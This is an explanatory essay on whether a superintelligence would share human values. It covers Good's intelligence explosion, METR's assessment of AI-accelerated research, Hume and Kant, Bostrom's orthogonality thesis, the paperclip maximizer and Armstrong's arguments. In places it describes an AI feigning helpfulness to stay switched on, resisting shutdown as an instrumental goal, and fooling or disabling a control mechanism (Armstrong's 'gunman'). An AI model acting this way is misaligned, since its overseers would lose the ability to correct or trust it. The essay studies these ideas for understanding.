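# Would a Superintelligence Share Human Values, and Would an Intelligence Explosion Be Good or Bad?

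## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and strategy. None exists yet, and people who expect one disagree about what it would want and whether its arrival would be good or bad. The outcome depends heavily on its goals, because a mind that could outthink all of its makers could probably get much of what it wanted. Most writers on the subject accept that those goals need not resemble human ones, but they disagree about whether this is bad.

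The definition concerns only performance. A superintelligence might or might not be conscious, and it might be one machine or many copies working together. The definition also leaves open whether it would have better moral judgement than people, because that is one of the matters in dispute.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Much of the modern debate goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that machines could come to improve themselves and leave people behind. The argument is short enough to set out in full:

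1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

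Step 3 follows from the definition, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. Step 4 depends instead on how much each round of improvement yields and how long each round takes.

Machines could design better machines without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation improves on the last by the same amount, the first takes twelve months to design, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The design times add up to 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, so any number of generations fits inside two years, and the result is an explosion that lasts until some physical limit stops it. Now suppose each generation takes twelve months but brings only half the improvement of the one before. The total improvement never exceeds twice the first, so progress levels off and there is no explosion. Which case is closer to the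 truth depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out and how much of the work has to wait for chip factories, electricity and slow experiments.

Experts have not agreed on how quickly machines would advance beyond human level. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked respondents to assume machines had reached roughly human level. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

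A machine as good as today's AI researchers at AI research would also be enough to start an intelligence explosion, even if it were not better than everyone at everything. The term has therefore widened to cover any rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each generation of AI helps to build a more capable one.

Good attached a condition to step 5 that people who quote him often drop. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and novelist, includes it. The machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is the only part of the argument about what the machine wants rather than what it can do.

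Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the century, but no one did. He also became less hopeful about the result. In the book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good still accepted his argument but suspected that the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

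### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Good pictured a machine that takes over from its designers. In late 2026, AI systems do this only partially, by helping human researchers build the next AI systems. The closest outside look at this is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, a small METR team examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

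*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading of those numbers, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

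The numbers are uncertain. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

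An explosion requires a pace of progress that keeps rising because of what it produces. Even a firm doubling would fall short if the pace then settled, since progress would follow a steeper straight line. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) extends the trend and gets less than a year to full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI without human help. Mowshowitz, who thinks disaster is the likely result, calls this extrapolation naive and allows that the estimates could be wrong.

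In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Two days later, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

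### Final, instrumental and tribal goals

The speed of an intelligence explosion matters to the argument over values because a faster one leaves less time to correct a mistake. Whether there is a mistake to correct depends on the more capable system's goals, and two kinds of goal need separate names.

An agent here means anything that chooses actions for their expected results. A chess program is an agent because it picks moves that lead towards checkmate, whether or not it feels any desire to win. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. If a woman buys petrol so that she can drive to work and earn money to feed her children, then feeding her children is her final goal, and buying petrol, getting to work and earning money are instrumental goals.

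Behaviour often doesn't show whether the goal behind it is final or instrumental. One AI system might help people because their welfare is among its final goals, and another because helpful systems stay switched on. The two would behave alike as long as helping kept the second system switched on, but might behave very differently once it didn't. If the instrumental convergence thesis is correct, agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, so different final goals would not guarantee different behaviour.

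Tribal goals are motives shaped by life in rival human groups: status, dominance, loyalty to one's own side and hostility to outsiders. People often hold them as final goals. A man may enjoy humiliating a rival even when he gains nothing by it, and a football supporter may want a rival team to lose a match that doesn't affect the league. A machine has no ancestors who competed for mates or fought neighbouring groups, so it might have no tribal goals, and many hopeful predictions start from that possibility.

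### Hume and Kant on whether reason sets ends

Would greater intelligence lead a machine to give up a final goal that people would find pointless or horrible? Philosophers argued over the general form of this question long before computers, and the field is still divided between two of their answers.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume answered no in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that reason discovers truths about what follows from what and what causes what. Such knowledge does not move anyone to act by itself. Learning that a bridge is unsafe keeps a walker off it only because the walker does not want to fall. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A desire, unlike a belief, does not describe the world and so cannot be false. People can reason badly by wanting something because of a false belief, or by choosing means that will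 not work, but their final goal is never contrary to reason. Hume even held that reason does not forbid preferring the ruin of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

If Hume was right, a more intelligent machine would have truer beliefs and better plans, but its intelligence would give it no reason to change its final goals. This view is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal.

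Immanuel Kant took the other side in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He agreed that many of reason's instructions depend on what a person wants. Someone who wants to play the piano well, for example, should practise. But Kant argued that some instructions bind every rational being whatever it wants. To test a principle, he asked whether one could will that everybody act on it. A man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep can succeed only because lenders believe promises, and if everyone acted as he does, lenders would stop believing them. Kant concluded that the man cannot consistently will that his principle become a universal law, so reason forbids the act whether or not he feels sympathy for the lender. Kant also argued that rational beings are ends in themselves, whom nobody may treat merely as a means.

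Kant said explicitly that this law applies to all rational beings, not just humans. It would therefore apply to a machine that reasoned in Kant's sense, and the machine would have a reason not to use people as raw material even if it felt nothing for them.

Neither Hume's nor Kant's account of morality settles whether a superintelligence would be moral, though Hume's can seem to support pessimism and Kant's optimism. Hume traced morality to sympathy and other sentiments, and his theory doesn't rule out a machine whose makers gave it something similar. Kant thought that people regularly know their duty and fail to do it, so a machine could presumably fail as well. A machine might also be a superb planner without being rational in Kant's sense, if it could never question whether its goals were worth having.

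Most of the later disputes depend on that last possibility. "Intelligence" can mean skill at finding means to any given goal, which may be called instrumental intelligence. It can also mean reflective intelligence, a general intelligence that includes the ability to examine and revise one's own goals. Readers who have the instrumental sense in mind will find it obvious that a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless goal forever, while those who have the reflective sense in mind will wonder how such a machine could count as brilliant.

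### Two standards for a good outcome

Writers who predict a good outcome mean different things by "good". Some mean that the roughly eight billion people alive today end up safe and better off, with a say in their own future. Others mean good from an impartial point of view, which counts the interests of every being affected, human or not, alive now or born later, and gives none of them extra weight because of their species.

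An outcome can be good by one of these standards and bad by the other. If machines displaced humanity and filled the galaxy with happy, creative, peaceful minds, that would be a catastrophe for humans now living, but it might be very good from an impartial point of view. Successionism is the view that it could be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. In the opposite case, a machine gives every living person a long and pleasant life, which is excellent for them, but the outcome is impartially bad because the billions of artificial minds that do the work are miserable.

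Surveys tend to fall between the two. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked about the "overall impact on humanity, in the long run", which includes future generations but not animals or machines. In the summer of 2024, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked a broader question about AI in general. Of the 4,260 researchers who took part, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are roughly equal and 9% that the risks are greater, according to Tech Brew (2025). In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

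### One premise, opposite conclusions

Optimists and pessimists can both accept that a superintelligence would not be like us, because they may have different human traits in mind. Humans are vain, cruel to outsiders and fond of power, but they also love their children, pity strangers and keep promises when nobody is looking. Someone who imagines a mind without the vanity and cruelty will expect it to be safer than most governments, while someone who imagines it without the pity will expect it to harm people without concern when they are in the way of its goals. A third person may imagine a mind free of human bias and expect it to see more clearly what is right.

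All three start from the same words but remove different things. The premise rules out only a mind with human motives, so each conclusion needs a further argument about what would replace those motives. The main positions offer different arguments, and one of them rejects the premise.

| Position | What it expects a superintelligence to want | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference: any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and most goals leave people out | Something unrelated to human welfare, with survival and resources as means to it | Bad |
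| No drive for power: a mind without tribal goals has no reason to dominate anyone | Whatever its designers set | Good |
| Better values: greater intelligence brings moral insight | What is right, including where people have got it wrong | Good, at least impartially |
| Human values by training: AI learns its values from human writing | Roughly what people want, faults included | Good or mixed |
| Successionism: the future can be good without human values | Ends of its own that may be worth pursuing | Good impartially, perhaps not for living humans |
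| Reflective intelligence: real intelligence includes judging one's own goals | Goals that survive its own scrutiny | Open, with disaster less likely than the pessimists think |

Some of these positions are compatible. A person could accept Bostrom's thesis that any goal can in principle go with any level of intelligence, and also believe that the AI systems companies build will pick up human values from human writing. Evidence for one need not count against the other, because the thesis is about which minds are possible and the claim about training is about which minds people are likely to make.

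## Why human motives are a poor guide to a machine's motives

People who expect a superintelligence to be unlike us usually give a reason from evolutionary biology. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, made the case early and at length. The argument has four steps:

1. Human drives such as anger and ambition are complex adaptations. They have many parts that work only together, and natural selection built them.
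2. Machinery of that kind does not appear in a computer program by chance. Something has to put it there.
3. People predict what another mind will do by imagining themselves in its place.
4. They therefore read human drives into machines, including machines that have none.

### Why a drive needs a cause

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky, illustrates the first step with an example in its 2006 draft. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently, the chance that one animal has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A gene that helps only alongside the other nine would almost never help, so natural selection would hardly favour it. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve piece by piece, and each piece must become common before later pieces can depend on it. This is why members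 of a species share their complex parts and differ mainly in details. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Likewise, people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise.

A computer program has no evolutionary history like ours. Yudkowsky thought a human instinct was about as likely to turn up in source code unprompted as a pizza was to grow on a palm tree. His argument rules out only instincts that appear by accident. A designer could still deliberately copy anger into a machine, and a system that learns from human text might pick up something like it.

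Our ancestors never met a powerful intelligence that wasn't human, so asking "what would I do?" was a good way to predict what one would do. People still do this even when they know better. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects said that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. Yet when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they tended to put God in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group, given the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, made the same kind of mistake, though less strongly. The experiment tested ideas about place and attention, not motives, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

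Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake of projecting human motives onto other minds with the old science fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why an insect would find her attractive. If asked, the artist might reply that advanced aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change, so the artist would still be assuming that the alien starts with a human preference. People can make the same mistake when they argue that a machine would reason its way to some human ambition.

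Human motives also feel like a simple explanation when they aren't. Yudkowsky (2006) compared two explanations of lightning. It takes a moment to say that Thor is angry and much longer to explain Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but the equations are far simpler than a brain capable of anger.

### Punching an AI in the nose

The main example in *Creating Friendly AI* is retaliation. If you punch a man in the nose, his adrenaline rises and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. A young AI has none of these reactions to a punch unless someone has built them in, so it has to work out what to do.

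An AI that was punched and knew nothing about people might conclude only that it shouldn't stand in the same place next time. A better-informed AI would realise that the attacker had aimed the punch, so moving would not help. It might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason and, on learning that it wasn't, ask the attacker to stop wanting such things.

Hitting back takes several more steps, and the first is to realize that the attacker wants to hurt the AI in particular. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic-control AI that needs 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion. Someone who hates the machine removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that its predictions will get worse, but it has no obvious reason to think that the attacker is targeting it and not the traffic. Games such as chess might teach it that two parties can be opponents. It would then have to learn that people are less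 likely to hit those who hit back, and weigh that deterrent effect against how onlookers would react to seeing a machine hit a human.

Retaliation would therefore be an instrumental goal, which the AI would pursue only when it expected some benefit. People who accepted this often told Yudkowsky that the AI would still turn retaliation into a reflex, because reflexes are faster. He answered that speed matters much more to a brain than to a computer. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so a person who stopped to reason in a fight would lose it. A processor that runs two billion steps a second can recheck its reasons almost instantly, and he guessed that a reflex would make the AI at most 1% faster. Judged by the AI's existing goals, that small gain would not make up for the times when retaliating by reflex damaged its other goals.

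This reasoning assumes a machine that derives each action from explicit goals. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might instead retrieve the idea of punching back from human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it. The footnote fits a system trained on human writing better than his main example does.

### Selfishness and rebellion

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to selfishness, which he called "an evolved trait". He used the word for any set of goals centred on the agent itself, not only greed. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so although people have broadly similar drives, each person's drives concern their own food, children and standing. A machine's goals need not centre on any individual. Yudkowsky suggested that if you pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was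 behind it.

An agent with goals may value itself because it needs to exist to achieve them. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would value its memory and skills as means, as he valued his computer, but he denied that this would make its own welfare one of its final goals. He added that human self-concern does not come simply from having goals. If it did, people would value their own goal systems, but they value the whole person, which is the unit that reproduces. His reply is sound, but a machine that protected itself purely as a means could still resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

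Some people told Yudkowsky that every superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure and minimise its pain. He replied that pleasure and pain are the feedback system of animals that evolved before general intelligence. An AI that slipped on a banana peel could work out what had distracted it and correct the fault without feeling pain.

He explained rebellion by tribal politics. For millions of years, politics within the group helped to decide who got food and mates, so humans evolved to notice exploitation, resent low status and replace the chief when they could. They also evolved to deceive themselves about it. Imagine four equally able candidates for chief:

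- The first admits to wanting the perks.
- The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else.
- The third also wants to serve and honestly but wrongly expects to do far better than the others.
- The fourth wants the perks and lies about being the best.

A tribe can often detect when someone is lying about their motives, but not when they are sincerely mistaken about them. Over many generations, this favours people who seek power while believing that they seek it for everyone's good.

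Some of Yudkowsky's critics thought that AI could be built only by artificial evolution and would acquire the same traits as humans that way. He answered that the process would have to recreate the pressures that produced those traits. For self-serving beliefs, these would include competition, politics and something like a face that gives liars away. He thought nobody could do this by accident. An AI without that history would have no buried resentment. Yudkowsky did not rule out that it would try to exterminate humanity, but he thought it would not make speeches about how humans had become obsolete like the dinosaurs.

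### From hope to warning

In 2001 Yudkowsky saw this mainly as good news. He thought it hopeless to keep a selfish mind enslaved if it could rewrite itself, but a mind built without selfishness would have none to suppress. Its builders could make friendliness to humans its only final goal and let it derive its other goals from that. The psychologist Steven Pinker is hopeful for a similar reason, since he thinks intelligence need not come with a drive to dominate.

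Even then, Yudkowsky did not expect friendliness to appear by itself. He thought that any AI of roughly human ability would find it useful to cooperate with people, because they could help or hurt it, even if its final goal was to exterminate them or to build a 200-foot cheesecake. That reason would disappear once the AI no longer needed people, so its programmers would have to build in any loyalty that lasted longer. A badly designed traffic controller might run over pedestrians to speed up traffic, without malice, because it had no idea that this was bad.

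*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, argues that Yudkowsky's 2001 argument can be read hopefully or gloomily. Machines with a nature unlike ours might be moral beings without our vices, or they might be so opaque that we could never be sure of their benevolence. The essay also objects that a being without longings much like ours could not sympathise with us, and so could not be our friend. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who defined friendliness by how a machine behaves, not by whether it shares human feelings. But it does raise a difficulty for his hope, because a machine without the human drives that lead to spite would also lack the ordinary source of sympathy.

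Yudkowsky later put more weight on that side of the argument. In a 2006 message, he asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to his new chapter. There he keeps the biological premise and asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot. He suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia do. If spite needs special machinery, so do pity and fairness, and they are no more likely to appear by chance.

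He urged readers not to think up reasons why an arbitrary powerful system would be friendly. Biologists before the 1960s had made that mistake about natural selection, expecting it to produce results that humans would find pleasant. He wrote that evolution is neither kind nor hostile to people, but still affects them. He feared that AI researchers would collect working algorithms without understanding why they worked, and then assume on equally weak grounds that the resulting system would be friendly.

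The premise does not establish the pessimistic conclusion either, as Yudkowsky admitted. He used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that a machine would do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect that it would. His examples of the fallacy include the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would. A pessimist also needs to argue that the goals people actually give machines are likely to be dangerous.

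### The opposite mistake

Someone who stops treating AI as human may start treating it as a stereotypical machine. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls this second error mechanomorphism. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but they also reject bad arguments for that conclusion.

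One such argument is that AIs will take revenge for being made to work without pay. This assumes that a machine has the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness. Another is that an AI will carry on blindly with its task, like a runaway lawn mower, and destroy humanity without realising that anyone objected. This assumes that a machine must be bad at understanding people. An AI good enough at predicting the world to be that dangerous would know exactly what its operators had meant, and the worry is that it wouldn't care. *The Matrix* combines both errors, since its machines are cold and logical yet feel disgust at human emotion.

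Their longest example comes from chess. In 1989 the world champion Garry Kasparov called the idea that a computer could ever beat him ridiculous, because a program would lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 he played IBM's Deep Blue, and in the first game the computer gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage that Kasparov thought no computer could calculate. He called the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move". Although he lost that game, he won the match and concluded that he could stay ahead of computers for a few more years, but he lost the rematch in 1997.

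Kasparov was right that Deep Blue had little of his intuition. It judged single positions crudely, but it searched so many continuations that moves with good long-term consequences still ranked highest. It also had no love of chess and no wish to prove itself, and lacking either might cripple a human player. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Kasparov had pictured a human player with some parts missing, whereas Deep Blue was doing the same job in a different way.

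Deep Blue is good evidence that a machine can pursue an outcome skilfully without human drives. This matters to the hopeful argument because a machine with no ambition could still be hard to stop. It is much weaker evidence of what a more general system would pursue, since Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal and the rules of chess confined it to the board.

### Is the single-minded machine a projection too?

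Critics have turned the charge of anthropomorphism back on the people who fear AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang did so in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, which *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI* (2022) quotes at length. Chiang starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this AI resembles a technology company, which pursues growth with no thought for the damage. He argues that billionaires expect a superintelligence to be ruthless because they are ruthless themselves. He adds that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in abstract proofs.

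The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replies that a resemblance is not evidence against a risk, since anyone can find one for any theory. One could say that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists draw in their universities' money. Alexander also disputes the history, saying that the worry came from Yudkowsky and from Bostrom at Oxford before Silicon Valley took it up. He does think the likeness between companies and dangerous AI is real. Facebook's staff know that people value offline friendships, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. If so, corporations are an existing example of something that understands human values but isn't moved by them, which makes the feared machine more plausible.

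Alexander's reply refutes the diagnosis but doesn't show that a superintelligence would be a single-minded maximiser, and his post offers little direct argument for that. Chiang's point about vagueness is better, but it isn't reassuring. As a commenter on Alexander's post observed, if a superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, we have no reason to suppose that most of them are safe to live with. Chiang also finds it odd that a machine could outthink everyone yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. That objection depends on whether intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals, and is separate from the claim about projection.

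The writer Venkatesh Rao makes a more philosophical version of the charge in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He argues that people take ill-defined traits they perceive in themselves, such as consciousness, intention and general intelligence, and imagine "super" versions of them in a machine. He thinks this makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, meaning that it has a coherent experience of a world. He doubts that models trained on scraped internet data, such as GPT-3, have such experience. He also objects to inferring general intelligence from narrow measures, such as how far ahead a program looks in a board game. By that measure, he says, a printed bus timetable that "thinks" a thousand moves ahead would be a genius.

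Rao is right that skill at one game is not general intelligence. His demand for inner experience is harder to defend, because the argument that AI could be dangerous doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes a powerful AI as an "optimization process", a system that reliably steers events towards a narrow range of outcomes. When a friend drives you to the airport through a strange city, you can predict where you will end up without being able to predict the turns. Natural selection is also an optimization process, though it has no mind, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov whether or not it had inner experience.

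Rao allows that a robot with a body, trained by moving through the world, might develop real experience. Commenting on his essay, a reader from the online forum LessWrong asks why such machines would be safe, given that they might one day run the equivalent of a brilliant scientist's brain a hundred times faster and copy themselves at will. In a separate comment, Rao maintains that any AI with full experience would pose only normal engineering risks, and that "aligning" it would at best be like aligning with sharks or the virus that causes Covid. This comparison weakens his argument, because people can recognize that a virus is dangerous without projecting human ambition onto it, and Rao concedes in the same comment that people are not doing great against viruses.

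## The argument that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine could have almost any goal, not only human ones. His orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

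Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph. If intelligence runs along the bottom and final goals run up the side, each point represents an agent. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly all of these agents are possible. One brilliant machine might want to cure disease, and another, equally brilliant, might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The graph is only a loose picture, because goals have no natural order from low to high.

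Bostrom uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, to mean skill at finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day, though he minds the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

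The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, went further in *General Purpose Intelligence*, writing that the thesis "taken literally, is false". For example, an agent could want to impress people who want it to be less efficient, or have a goal so complicated that checking it takes twenty years. He therefore defended a narrower claim: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are not unmanageably complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

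These exceptions give us little reason to think that intelligence guarantees kindness. A desire for paperclips, for example, is simple and has nothing to do with the agent's own intelligence, so they don't rule it out.

### The paperclip example

The standard example of the thesis is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It is usually traced to *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where Bostrom uses it twice, first to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. In the same passage he describes a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to free itself. He regards both machines as possible.

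Bostrom returns to the paperclip example when he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom still thought that the safest course was to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help with other dangers.

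LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives a rival account of the example's origin. It credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list, and attributes a different lesson to him. In Bostrom's version the programmers give the machine the wrong goal, while in Yudkowsky's they aim at some other goal but the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to people. Both versions assume that a machine with such a goal could be highly intelligent.

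### One planner with two utility functions

The standard model of a rational agent shows why this assumption is plausible. A utility function, U, gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action *a*, the agent estimates the probability P(*o* | *a*) that outcome *o* will follow. It then calculates the action's expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

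The symbol Σ means the agent adds up the results for all the outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities are its beliefs, the search through possible actions is its planning, and U is its final goal.

Suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory next to a small hospital. A storm cuts off the electricity, and the only working generator belongs to the factory. Five patients will die without power. The machine can keep the generator or lend it to the hospital, and it has these beliefs:

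| Action | Outcome | Probability | Paperclips made | Patients saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | The production line runs all night | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Keep | The line jams | 0.1 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Lend | The cable to the hospital holds | 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Lend | The cable fails and the factory restarts late | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0 |

If utility is the number of paperclips, keeping the generator scores 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 9,200 and lending it scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the machine keeps it. If utility is instead the number of patients saved and nothing else changes, keeping the generator scores 0 and lending it scores 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the machine lends it.

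The first machine knew everything the second one knew. Both believed that the patients would probably live if the hospital had the generator. Greater skill would not make the machines agree either. If both became better engineers, raising the chance of a smooth night from 0.9 to 0.99 and of a working cable from 0.8 to 0.99, the first would expect 9,920 paperclips from keeping the generator and only 10 from lending it. The second would expect to save 4.95 patients instead of 4.

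A machine can also care about both paperclips and patients. If it values each patient saved as much as *w* paperclips, lending scores 200 + 4*w*, which is more than 9,200 only if *w* is greater than 2,250. A machine that valued each life at 2,000 paperclips would therefore let the patients die, even though it cared about them.

The formula shows that the thesis holds for any agent with a separate, replaceable utility function. But human brains don't appear to have one, and neither do the neural networks behind today's AI systems.

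### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

A critic could reply that beliefs and goals are not so separate. If the machine thought hard enough, it might conclude that letting the patients die was wrong, and that belief alone might motivate it. Hume would have denied this, since he held that no belief motivates without a desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but does not want the thesis to depend on it, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

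He appeals first to overriding desires. An agent might have a standing desire so strong that it outweighs any motive the agent's beliefs could produce. In the hospital example, the belief that letting patients die is wrong might itself give the machine a motive worth 2,000 paperclips per patient. The belief would then motivate the machine, as the critic supposed, but the machine would still keep the generator because its desire for paperclips would be stronger.

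His second reply is that a highly intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. His third is that a powerful system might have nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, yet its builders could make it pursue any goal they chose.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these replies describe possibilities without proving them. A critic could answer the first reply by insisting that seeing clearly what is right overrides every other desire. But that is a much stronger claim than that moral beliefs motivate to some degree, and the fact that people often do what they sincerely believe is wrong counts against it.

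One objection to the second reply is that a superintelligence would presumably outdo people at ethics too. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that it might. But he argues that it could give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers without caring what it ought to do, because the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. Bostrom suggests that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan perfectly yet lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

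### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly, and Armstrong set out to argue for it more fully. He was responding to the common instinct that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality for itself. In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it got people with that instinct to defend it with arguments. He set aside whether there are moral truths and asked what goals a machine could have.

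**Such agents can exist.** Armstrong begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI seeks as much reward as possible, and its method works for any reward signal. No computer could run it, so Armstrong imagines giving such an agent a goal, G, and asking it to design a machine that could run in our world and would pursue G well. If it succeeded, an intelligent machine with goal G would be possible.

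Someone who denies that such a machine is possible must believe that this designer would fail, that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong reason to try would also fail, and that no training or evolution could produce the machine. This is hard to believe when the machine's goal is to make paperclips. But the thought experiment doesn't prove that the designer would succeed. It is mainly a challenge to the sceptic to name a goal that the designer couldn't give the machine and explain why.

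**Humans could build AIs of about human ability with a wide range of goals.** If such an AI had an explicit utility function, its programmers could simply replace that function. Many designs don't have one, so Armstrong starts from human goals, which already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. People who could build a human-level AI at all could presumably copy these goals into it. They could then widen the range by altering the goals. For example, they might start with a charity worker who is obsessed with saving the lives of people he never meets, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". Armstrong admits that this kind of alteration is speculative.

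Armstrong also proposes a method that does not require surgery. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. The method is to build the worker and the gunman into one machine. The gunman can be a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes the worker when there isn't enough. The whole machine then pursues G, although the worker wants only to survive. This works only for goals that the gunman can measure, and only while the worker cannot fool or disable it.

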